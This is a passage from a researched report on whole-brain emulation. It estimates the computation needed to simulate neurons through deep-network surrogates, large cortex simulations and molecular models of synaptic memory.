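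That AUC is less impressive than it looks, because only one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike. The team turned the network's probabilities into spikes using a threshold at which 0.2% of the empty milliseconds produce a false alarm. That is about two false alarms for every real spike, though some of them may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the cell's NMDA receptors, one of its two kinds of excitatory receptor, and increased the input so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a network of the same shape when the receptors were in place.

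### Why dendrites make the cell harder to predict

Both kinds of receptor respond to the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors also need the voltage around them to be high already, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks the channel. In the model, their conductance depends on the voltage roughly as follows, with V in millivolts:

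g(V) = g_max / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.08V))

Between −70 and −40 millivolts, g rises about tenfold. An active synapse raises the voltage nearby, which makes its neighbours more effective, and their current raises the voltage further. If enough nearby synapses are active, this feedback produces an NMDA spike, a surge of voltage within one stretch of dendrite. The NMDA current also takes about 70 milliseconds to fade, so inputs that arrive tens of milliseconds apart can reinforce each other.

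The feedback stays local because a dendrite is a thin, leaky cable, so voltage fades with distance. Twenty input spikes may therefore have a large effect if they arrive on one branch and a small effect if they are scattered across the cell, whereas a point neuron responds identically in both cases. The order of the inputs also matters. Beniaguev and colleagues modelled a single branch with nine synapses, where activating them from the tip inwards has a different effect from activating them in the opposite direction. A network with just four hidden units captured this difference, and its predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values.

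Human dendrites may be able to respond to either of two excitatory inputs but not to both together. No single integrate-and-fire neuron can do this, because if each input alone can push it over its threshold, the two together will as well. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describe calcium spikes in human dendrites that are largest when the stimulus is just strong enough to trigger them, and shrink when it is stronger. In a model, a dendrite with such spikes responds to either input alone but not to both.

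How much the brain relies on these effects is less certain. Carlsmith notes that many of the results come from tissue slices and that some of the effects need particular patterns of input. He also cites experiments in which simple threshold models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of real pyramidal cells. But the experimenters injected current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites.

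### What the deep network costs

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the seven-layer network from its shape. The first layer applies 128 filters to 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds, and each of the other six applies 128 filters to the 128 units below it:

- First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiplications

The network performs these 9.2 million multiplications every millisecond, each followed by an addition, for a total of about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 15,000 times the figure for single Hodgkin-Huxley compartments.

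Most of this computation goes into reading the inputs, so a shallower network doesn't necessarily need much less of it. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units that reads 43 milliseconds of input, like the one that scored 0.9769, needs 7 million multiplications per millisecond. If the network for the cell without NMDA receptors read the same span, it needed only about a quarter less computation.

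The deep network may not do less arithmetic than Hay's model, although Beniaguev and colleagues found it several orders of magnitude faster. Starting from an earlier report of a 2,000-fold speed-up, Carlsmith very loosely guessed that Hay's model needs 10^13 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^24 for a brain. Counting compartments gives a far lower figure, 7.7 × 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. Even with twenty times as many operations, to allow for the extra ion channels and finer time steps, the model would need 1.5 × 10^10, slightly less than the network. Part of the speed-up may come from hardware, since graphics chips are very good at the simple, parallel arithmetic of neural networks.

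The whole-brain total is also calculated as if every neuron were a large pyramidal cell. Shapira and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about 16 billion, and running deep networks for those neurons alone would take 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith did not consider the result strong evidence that brains need so much computation, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Beniaguev and colleagues agreed that their network's size was only an upper bound, and released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

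### The same cell with 8,104 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one by changing the design. A convolutional network keeps no record of the cell's state, so it has to work everything out again each millisecond from recent input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron carries about 20 numbers forward in time, much as a real cell carries forward its voltage and its calcium level. Each number m fades at its own rate and receives an update Δm:

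m(t) = κ × m(t − 1) + λ × (1 − κ) × Δm(t), where κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

The time constant τ sets how long a memory lasts, and λ sets how quickly it can change. A network with one hidden layer of 40 units computes Δm from the input spikes and the previous memories. This version has 53,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the input from neighbouring synapses in 45 groups of 100, treating each group like a branch of the dendrite. Only these 45 sums enter the small network. The predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored which synapses were neighbours, as one would expect if nearby synapses interact.

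The table compares the models on Hay's cell with its NMDA receptors. The estimates of computation treat each parameter as used once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. They leave out some smaller steps, such as calculating how the effect of each input fades.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, fitted to the data | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
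| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.991 | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5.3 × 10^8 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

The integrate-and-fire neuron takes more computation here than the 5,000 FLOP/s above because this count includes reading all 1,278 inputs every millisecond. By the same count, a Branch-ELM needs only about six times as much computation as the integrate-and-fire neuron and predicts spikes far better. Of its 8,104 parameters, 4,500 are synapse weights, and the other 3,600 or so cover everything else the dendrites and cell body do. Using those 3,600 parameters takes 7 × 10^6 FLOP/s, about six times as much as one Hodgkin-Huxley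 compartment.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser on Carlsmith's report, had given a reason to expect such a modest increase. Dendrites form a tree, so the number of places where inputs can combine in complicated ways can't exceed the number of inputs. In Carlsmith's example, adding up 1,000 inputs and applying one threshold-like function takes 1,010 operations, while splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, takes 1,120. The argument is weaker for event-driven programs, which might have to update every branch at every step.

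Better design cut the estimated computation for a human brain about a thousandfold in three years, with the same data and the same standard of accuracy. The first estimate was more than twice the peak speed of the whole Colossus campus, while the Branch-ELM estimate is below the speed of the supercomputer LineShine. The computation used by the first working surrogate is therefore a poor guide to the least computation required for the cell's function. Nobody has shown that 5,329 parameters is the minimum either.

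The same applies to a popular description of the 2021 result. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial ones, roughly the size of the seven-layer network. The ELM neuron needs only 40 hidden units and 20 memories.

### Human cells and rat cells

A human neuron may need a larger surrogate than a rat's. Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, including Beniaguev, compared models of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells in a paper published in July 2026. They trained networks of one fixed size on every cell, with three layers of 128 units, and converted the AUC into a complexity index:

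index = log10(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, where the team posted its trained networks on Hugging Face, rat cells score from 0.19 to 0.25 and human cells from 0.31 to 0.43. Because the index is logarithmic, these scores mean that the shortfall from a perfect AUC is on average about twice as large for human cells as for rat cells.

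An earlier version of the paper, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the density and voltage response of the NMDA receptors. Measurements of real cells fit this explanation. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 total 11.6 millimetres on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Shapira and colleagues report that a model human cell can hold about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, and a rat cell 14.

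The index doesn't measure how much more computation a human cell needs, because the network's size stayed the same. If a human cell needed a Branch-ELM ten times as large, a whole brain would need 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, still less than a hundredth of the first estimate. But the 24 models had passive dendrites, without voltage-sensitive channels, so they leave out the calcium spikes that may make human cells even more complex.

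Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) presents the result as a possible explanation of human cognition. The index measures only how hard a cell's output is to predict, not how much useful work the cell does. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

### What the surrogates have not learned

All these networks imitate a model of a neuron, so any mistakes in that model carry over to them. Training on a living cell would require recording which of its thousands of synapses received each spike, and the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that nobody can yet do this reliably. The training inputs were also random, while a dendrite in a real brain may receive patterns that are rare in random input. Shapira and colleagues expect microscope maps of entire human neurons to improve the detailed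 models by showing the location and size of the synapses.

Each surrogate was also trained on only one cell, with one shape. Most of Spieler and colleagues' training runs took up to a day on one graphics chip. At a day per neuron, training 10^11 surrogates on Colossus's 670,000 chips would take about 400 years. An emulation would therefore need surrogates that work for a whole type of neuron and take the individual cell's shape as an extra input.

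The surrogates also cannot learn as a brain does, because the synapses in Hay's model had fixed strengths while the cell ran. One could change the synapse weights in a Branch-ELM, but it has never been trained on a cell whose synapses were changing, so its predictions might be wrong. Changes in a real synapse also depend on conditions in the surrounding dendrite, such as the activity of nearby receptors, but the surrogates predict only the voltage and spikes at the cell body. To support learning, they would have to predict those local conditions too, or the emulation would need a separate rule for them.

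It is also unclear whether an AUC of 0.991 is good enough. Carlsmith cites a simulation in which Izhikevich and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman altered one spike among millions, and within half a second the whole network fired in a different pattern. If a brain is that sensitive, no surrogate could match it spike for spike. As in the dispute between Lee and Hanson, small random errors may be harmless even if a slight bias shared by every cell is not, and tests on a single neuron can't tell the two apart.

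## Simulated mouse cortex: what biological detail costs and adds

Researchers can test whether the errors of simplified neurons matter in a network by modeling the same piece of tissue twice, once with detailed neurons and once with simple ones, and comparing the two. Few groups have done this, partly because a detailed model takes years to build and needs a supercomputer to run.

### From a speck of rat cortex to a whole mouse cortex

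The best-known detailed model came from the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram and colleagues modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model has about 31,000 neurons of 207 types and about 37 million synapses. Each neuron is a compartment model with hundreds of segments. The team ran the circuit on an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer.

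The team had no wiring diagram of this tissue to copy, so they filled the volume with digital neurons whose shapes biologists had traced under a microscope. They then noted where the neurons' branches came close to each other, and kept only as many of these contacts as measurements of real tissue allowed.

Simulating the 31,000 neurons of such a circuit in real time would take about 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s if each had 639 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, like Hay's cell. That is a small fraction of a modern graphics chip's peak speed, though brain simulators rarely get close to that peak.

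Ten years later, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' announcement, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). It has about 300 times as many neurons and 700 times as many synapses as the Blue Brain circuit. The team based the model on the Allen Institute in Seattle's databases of cell types and of connections between regions.

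Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's side of the project, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. Even much smaller models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

### What the Fugaku run implies for a human brain

The run provides a measured cost to set against the roadmap's estimate for compartment models. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report that it used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. The whole machine has 158,976 nodes and a rated speed of 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A ceiling on the computation per neuron follows in three steps:

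- Rated speed of the nodes in use: 4.42 × 10^17 × 145,728 / 158,976 = 4.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Operations they could perform in 32 seconds: 4.1 × 10^17 × 32 = 1.3 × 10^19
- Share of each of the 9 million neurons in the paper's title: 1.3 × 10^19 / 9 × 10^6 = 1.4 × 10^12

Simulating one neuron for one second therefore took at most 1.4 × 10^12 operations. At that rate, simulating 10^11 neurons in real time would take at most 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 14 times the roadmap's printed figure for level 5.

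The processors performed far fewer operations than their rated speed allowed, because they spent most of their time waiting for data. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the program sustained 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the rated speed. At that rate, simulating each neuron took 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second, and simulating a human brain in real time would take 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a quarter of the roadmap's figure.

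The lower number is an estimate of the arithmetic in the model, and the higher one indicates how large a machine this program would need if its efficiency stayed the same. A machine rated at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s would be about 200 times as fast as the Colossus campus.

The rough agreement with the roadmap is partly luck, because the Fugaku model has fewer compartments per neuron than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, but each needs more computation. They assumed 10,000, and the model has hundreds. If it has 500, each takes about 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s, some 40 times Izhikevich's count for a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment. Part of the difference probably comes from updating almost 3,000 synapses per neuron, which Izhikevich's count leaves out. The measured computation per neuron is also about 34 times the 7.7 × 10^8 FLOP/s that counting compartments gave for Hay's cell, though far below the 10^13 FLOP/s that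 Carlsmith loosely guessed.

Like the earlier totals based on Hay's cell, the whole-brain figure is calculated as if every neuron were a cortical cell. Most are tiny cerebellar cells, which should need much less computation. At the mouse simulation's rate per neuron, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex alone would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, though they are larger than a mouse's and might need more.

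The contents of the compartments matter as much as their number. *Publication*, a page by the developers of the simulation program Neulite, says the run used "perisomatic" neurons. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that such a model places the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces the real axon with a simplified artificial one. The released program places synapses at random positions within the rules for which cells connect. Its synapses follow a fixed rise and fall, so they lack the voltage-dependent feedback of NMDA receptors.

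The Fugaku model thus uses hundreds of compartments per neuron to represent the shape of its dendrites, but leaves out most of the effects that need this detail and make a dendrite hard to replace with something simpler. Removing the NMDA receptors from Hay's cell was enough for a network with one hidden layer to predict its spikes.

The settings of these neurons also come from limited data. According to the Allen Institute's *perisomatic single neurons*, a search program adjusts the density of each type of channel until the model matches a real cell's response to current steps of a single strength. The institute then tests the model on the other stimuli the real cell received.

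Arkhipov said that the cortex model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input, and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons. He also warned that a model can run well on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong. He thinks a simulation of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, each simulated second would take about six hours.

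### Point neurons at human scale

Simulations that use point neurons have already reached the number of neurons in a human brain. The table compares some of them with the Fugaku run.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, compartment neurons | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | up to 32 s |
| Macaque visual areas, point neurons | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics chips | 15 s |
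| Human hemisphere, point neurons | 3.5 million | 42 billion | 768 processor cores | about 94 s |
| Cat-scale cortex, point neurons | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 643 s for each spike per second that neurons average |
| Human brain, point neurons | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not reported |

IBM ran the cat-scale simulation, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives its size and speed in a review of earlier simulations. EBRAINS, a European research platform, is the source for the size of the hemisphere model. The model's computing time is derived from *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, which gives a figure of about 200 core-hours for ten seconds of activity. The model has far fewer neurons than a real hemisphere because it represents each region with a small sample.

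The macaque figures are from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They also estimate that JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, could hold 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of the human cortex. This is an extrapolation, since the largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

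To test whether larger networks would fit in memory, they had four chips each build their share of a network as if thousands of other chips held the rest, and measured the memory used. This works because each chip can build its share without communicating with the others. The method doesn't show how fast the network would run, because no spikes travel between the chips.

Feng and colleagues ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain, on China's LineShine supercomputer. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how strongly to connect the blocks. The main phase took about 49 minutes, but they do not report how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so we cannot calculate the computation needed per simulated second. The run sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak speed.

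Communication is one reason for the low efficiency. When a neuron fires, the program has to notify processors all over the machine. These messages average only 357 bytes, but the links between nodes need messages of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are heading the same way. Because a spike takes time to reach its target, they also send many messages early, while the processors are busy with other work.

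Memory is the other difficulty. The program can save memory by discarding a neuron's synapses and recreating them from a stored random seed whenever the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. The method works because the synapses are generated at random and never change, so it would not work for an emulation. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store every synapse that differs from what a formula predicts, and update the synapses as the person learned.

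The scientific results are also slight for a model of this size. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic settings and describe the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered. They do not test whether the whole network behaves like a person's brain.

### The same circuit built twice

In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute directly compared two versions of a model of the first area of a mouse's cortex to process images. Both versions had about 230,000 neurons in 17 classes, with identical wiring. In one, about 52,000 neurons at the centre were compartment models, surrounded by simple neurons. In the other, every neuron was modelled as a point.

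Both versions received the same simulated signals from the eye, including responses to moving stripes and films. Billeh and colleagues compared them with each other and with recordings from live mice. The two versions had similar distributions of firing rates, and the compartments made little difference for the questions the team asked.

The wiring mattered more than the detail in each cell model. To make the simulated neurons realistically selective for the direction of moving stripes, the team had to strengthen synapses between neurons that prefer similar directions. A more detailed model of each cell would not have provided that rule. The worm and fly models' predictions also depended heavily on the signs and strengths of connections.

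The agreement is limited evidence for two reasons. Billeh and colleagues adjusted the synaptic strengths of each version separately until its firing rates were realistic, so some of the similarity came from that adjustment. The detailed neurons also had active ion channels only at the cell body, like those in the Fugaku run, so the comparison tested whether the shape of the dendrites matters but not whether their calcium spikes do.

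Including the shape of neurons lets researchers test how the position of synapses affects electrical currents in the cortex. *Uncovering Circuit Mechanisms of Current Sinks and Sources with Biophysical Simulations of Primary Visual Cortex* (Atle Rimehaug and colleagues, 2023) later compared the detailed version with recordings of the currents flowing into and out of cells at different depths of the cortex. Moving synapses to other places on the dendrites changed the pattern of currents but had little effect on firing rates, while changing the strengths of synapses altered firing rates but had little effect on the currents.

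So the right level of detail depends on what the model has to predict. To explain the electrical signals that an electrode picks up between cells, a researcher needs to know where on each dendrite the current enters. But putting a synapse in the wrong position would not change the firing rates in this model much.

Blue Brain's circuit offers a harder test, because its pyramidal cells have active dendrites and its excitatory synapses include NMDA receptors. Christian Rössert and colleagues reduced it to point neurons in *Automated Point-neuron Simplification of Data-driven Microcircuit Models* (2016). They did so in two stages:

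1. They moved every synapse to the cell body. To make up for the dendrite that the signal no longer crossed, they smoothed and delayed each synaptic current with a filter calculated from the cell's shape.
2. They fitted a point neuron to each cell, so that it gave the same spikes as the detailed cell when both received these filtered currents.

The two circuits agreed well overall in the same simulated experiments. The detailed circuit switches sharply from irregular firing to synchronised bursts when conditions such as the calcium level around the cells change. The point-neuron circuit was slightly further from this switch, so it was a little less excitable than the detailed one.

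This is better evidence for scale separation than the visual cortex model, because the point neurons replaced cells with much richer dendrites. But Rössert and colleagues fitted them around one level of activity, similar to that of a living animal. A drug, a seizure or deep sleep could push the tissue outside the range where the fit holds. An emulation has to work in all the states its original passes through, so it might need several sets of fitted neurons, or neurons whose settings vary with conditions.

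A modeller can also represent a neuron at a level of detail between a single point and hundreds of compartments. Oren Amsalem and colleagues, in *An Efficient Analytical Reduction of Detailed Nonlinear Neuron Models* (2020), collapse each main branch of a neuron into a single cylinder. They place synapses and channels on the cylinder so that each keeps its original influence on the cell body. The reduced cells ran 40 to 250 times faster, closely reproduced the original voltages and could still perform some of the computations of real dendrites.

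All these comparisons use statistics such as firing rates, because no two versions of a cortical circuit would match spike for spike. EBRAINS reports that in the human hemisphere model, a change to a single spike spreads through the network almost as fast as the delays between neurons allow. These tests also use synapses that do not store new memories, so two versions with matching firing rates over an afternoon might still diverge over months of learning.

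### Unmeasured parameters and missing tasks

Critics of detailed models object that nobody has measured most of the numbers in them. Blue Brain's circuit has 55 types of neuron by shape, which makes thousands of possible kinds of connection, and laboratories had characterised only about 20 of them. The rest came from rules generalised from those. With so many unmeasured values, a model may match recordings for the wrong reasons. Prinz and colleagues' model of a lobster circuit had only three neurons, and 450,000 different settings produced its normal rhythm.

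Markram and colleagues reply that they set the circuit's parameters from measurements of single cells and pairs of cells, and did not tune it to produce realistic network activity. The assembled circuit then reproduced the results of several experiments they had not used to build it. This is a fair answer to the charge that they fitted the circuit to the result. It is less persuasive as evidence that only their circuit would work, because another set of guesses about the unmeasured connections might have passed the same tests.

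Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, accept that models still lack enough data, and that very few datasets record both activity and wiring in the same animal. On this view, the large simulations are frameworks to which new measurements can be added, and a run on Fugaku shows only that the computing is feasible.

Another objection is that the simulated tissue doesn't produce any behaviour. Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued in *The Use and Abuse of Large-scale Brain Models* (2014) that a large model should be tied to behaviour, and that its builders should be able to vary the level of detail. Eliasmith's own model, Spaun, has 2.5 million point neurons and performs eight tasks. It can recognise handwritten digits, remember a list of them, and write its answers with a simulated arm.

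Spaun's designers decided what each part should do and then calculated connection strengths that would make it do that. Spaun therefore does not copy any animal's wiring. It is close to what Lee had expected, which was new software based on a high-level theory of the brain.

The Allen Institute's model can also be trained to do tasks. In *A Data-based Large-scale Model for Primary Visual Cortex Enables Brain-like Robust and Versatile Visual Processing* (2022), Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass trained the synapses of the point-neuron version with machine learning methods. It learned five visual tasks, including recognising digits and detecting when an image had changed, and it tolerated noise well. But training replaced synaptic strengths based on measurements with ones that suited the tasks. It is also unclear what task would be right for a small patch of cortex, since in a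 mouse it works only as part of a larger brain.

### Networks trained on recordings

A different approach predicts the activity of the cortex from what the animal sees, without simulating cells. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues did this in *Foundation Model of Neural Activity Predicts Response to New Stimulus Types* (2025). They showed films to eight mice and recorded over 900 minutes of activity in the visual cortex, using a microscope to watch neurons glow as calcium entered them. They then trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response from the film and the mouse's behaviour.

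The network has four parts. One estimates what reached the retina, given where the eye was pointing. Another tracks the mouse's running and pupil size, which affect how strongly neurons respond. A shared core extracts features from the film over time, and a final layer combines these features into a prediction for each neuron. For a new mouse, the team left the core unchanged and trained only the other parts, which takes much less data than training the whole network from scratch.

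Neurons respond differently each time a mouse sees the same film, so no model could predict a single response perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore used a normalised score:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs is the correlation between the predicted response and the neuron's average response over repeated showings. CC_max is the highest correlation any model could reach, given how much the responses vary. The network beat an earlier leading model on this score by roughly a quarter to a half. Although its core was trained only on natural films, it also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns.

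The settings that the network learned for each neuron also carried information about anatomy. One of the mice came from MICrONS, a project that recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues could use the settings to predict a neuron's anatomical type, some features of its dendrites, and something about which neurons connect.

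In *Functional Connectomics Reveals General Wiring Rule in Mouse Visual Cortex* (2025), Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the network to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to connect than the closeness of their branches would predict. Responding to the same place did not make connection more likely than that prediction. Billeh and colleagues had needed a similar rule to make their simulated neurons selective.

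*OmniMouse* (2026) trained networks on recordings of 3.1 million neurons from 73 mice and found that predictions kept improving with more recordings but improved little with larger networks. If that holds, data limits these models more than computing power does, as with the detailed simulations.

These networks fall short as emulations because the units in the shared core do not correspond to neurons or synapses, and the predicted neurons do not affect one another. If a modeller deletes one neuron from Wang's network, every other prediction stays the same, whereas in a living mouse the neuron's partners would respond differently. The network also cannot predict what happens when a drug blocks one type of ion channel, because it has no ion channels. Billeh's point-neuron model can at least predict the effect of deleting a neuron, although the prediction may be wrong.

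The recordings cannot settle the matter either, because two neurons may become active together when one excites the other or when both receive the same signal from the eye. A network can predict their activity equally well in both cases. Randi and colleagues told these cases apart in the worm by stimulating one neuron at a time. Researchers can do the same for small groups of cells in a mouse, but a cortex of ten million neurons has about 10^14 pairs, too many to test this way.

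## The synapse: does memory require simulating molecules?

Most of the cortex simulations in the last section had synapses that store no new memories, so they can't show how much detail learning requires. Real synapses change through long chains of chemical reactions, which are the best reason to think that an emulation must include detail below the level of the neuron.

### The case for molecules

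On Soft Machines, Jones argues that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule, not the neuron or the synapse. He draws on a 1995 paper by Dennis Bray, who pointed out that a protein can work as a logic gate. An enzyme may be active only when a particular small molecule is attached to it, and its product can switch another enzyme on or off. Networks of such proteins let an amoeba respond to its surroundings without neurons. In Jones's account, neurons inherited this machinery and added electrical signals.

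Jones also has a more practical objection. The equations for a synapse contain numbers that differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain processes information. Without a molecular account of those changes, researchers would have to measure the numbers at every synapse, which nobody can do in a living brain.

McLean's example of ATP comes from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that evolution has tied the brain's metabolism and signalling together, so that few other materials could do the same job. A passage of hers in *Is the mind a program?* describes how ATP affects signals as well as carrying energy. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, use it to pass on waves of calcium that alter the activity of neurons. Inside neurons, ATP acts partly through cyclic AMP, a molecule that can change a cell's responses in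 under a second and helps control the release of calcium stored in the cell.

*Adenosine signalling to astrocytes coordinates brain metabolism and function* (2024) supports part of this picture. It identifies a receptor through which astrocytes sense the activity of neurons, and links cyclic AMP in astrocytes to the energy supply that sleep and memory depend on.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, also considers hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons. Testosterone influences aggression, and drugs can bring on sleep or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing any connections between neurons. Mandelbaum concludes that properties below the level of the neuron matter to psychology. He thinks emulation would be unfeasible even in the medium to far term if it required copying every molecule.

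All these examples depend on how much of a substance is present in some region. A sleeping pill works even though nobody controls which receptors its molecules reach. The examples therefore support adding concentrations to a model (level 6 on the roadmap) rather than individual molecules. Cao's doubts are mainly about copying everything a brain does. In a footnote, she is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter there.

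### From calcium to a larger spine

Learning is a harder test because it depends on what happens inside individual synapses. Neuroscientists call the lasting strengthening of a synapse long-term potentiation, or LTP. It typically takes place on a spine, a tiny knob on a dendrite that receives one excitatory synapse.

It usually begins with calcium. Because NMDA receptors need both glutamate and a raised voltage, they admit calcium when the sending and receiving cells are active together. A modeller can replace the ions with a concentration c, which rises with each such event and then fades:

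dc/dt = −c/τ + (calcium entering)

Many learning rules weaken the synapse when the calcium concentration c is moderately raised and strengthen it when c is high. At a typical resting concentration of 0.1 micromolar, a spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres contains only about six free calcium ions on average, so the actual number often differs a lot from the average. The rule therefore needs a random term of the right size. Such a term is easy to add, and Jones himself says that a simulation would take its randomness from a pseudo-random number generator.

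Calcium then activates CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. A CaMKII molecule typically has 12 units, which can also attach phosphates to each other and so stay active after the calcium has gone. If each unit is either on or off, one molecule has 2^12, or 4,096, possible states, and a spine contains many such molecules. In 1985 John Lisman proposed that an enzyme that activates other copies of itself could form a switch with two stable settings. Shouval, Flores-Obando and Sacktor (2024) report in *Maintenance of synaptic plasticity by negative-feedback of synaptic protein elimination* that the equations of Lisman's model reduce exactly to a single equation. Lisman's model was already simplified, however, and for detailed models of the 12-unit enzyme they say only that one equation may capture the general behaviour.

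Active CaMKII helps add AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the same amount of glutamate lets in more current. This step is the easiest to simplify because the receiving neuron responds to the total current, so a single number for the synapse's strength can represent its receptors.

The spine also grows, and over the following hours the cell makes new proteins that stabilise the change. A common explanation for how these proteins end up at the right synapses is that strong stimulation leaves a temporary chemical tag on a synapse, and only tagged synapses capture the proteins. In *Molecular Constraints on Synaptic Tagging and Maintenance of Long-Term Potentiation*, Smolen, Baxter and Byrne (2012) used a model of only the key molecules to reproduce tagging, capture, and the lasting strengthening and weakening of synapses.

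A rule that changes only the strength of synapses would still miss some of what learning does. NIMH's *Study illuminates the structural features of memory formation* describes an experiment in which researchers labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned a task, then examined the hippocampus with an electron microscope about a week later. According to the abstract, which Carboncopies (2025) reproduces, particular synapses had grown, and the labelled neurons had gained connections through swellings on their axons that each contact several partners. Neurons that had been active together were not much more likely to connect with each other than with other neurons. A model that only wired together neurons that fire together would therefore have got this circuit wrong.

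The learning had also changed mitochondria, which supply energy, and contacts with astrocytes. Images can't show whether these changes help store the memory or merely support larger synapses. If they only provide support, a model can leave them out as long as it preserves the synapse's strength.

### How a memory outlasts its molecules

A memory can last for decades, but the proteins involved in strengthening synapses last for days, weeks or at most months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025). Francis Crick described this problem in 1984 and suggested that proteins might interact in a way that continues while new copies replace old ones.

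*KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of proteins that seems to work this way. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses and, unlike most related enzymes, stays active without a continuing signal. KIBRA holds it in place at the synapses that were active during learning. Individual PKMζ molecules last only days in a living mouse.

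In slices of mouse hippocampus, the researchers first strengthened one set of synapses with a burst of stimulation. Three hours later, they added the drug ζ-stat, which stops the two proteins from binding. The strengthened synapses returned to normal within hours, while unstimulated synapses in the same slice hardly changed. The strengthening did not come back when the researchers washed the drug out, so the bond appears to maintain the change and not merely express it.

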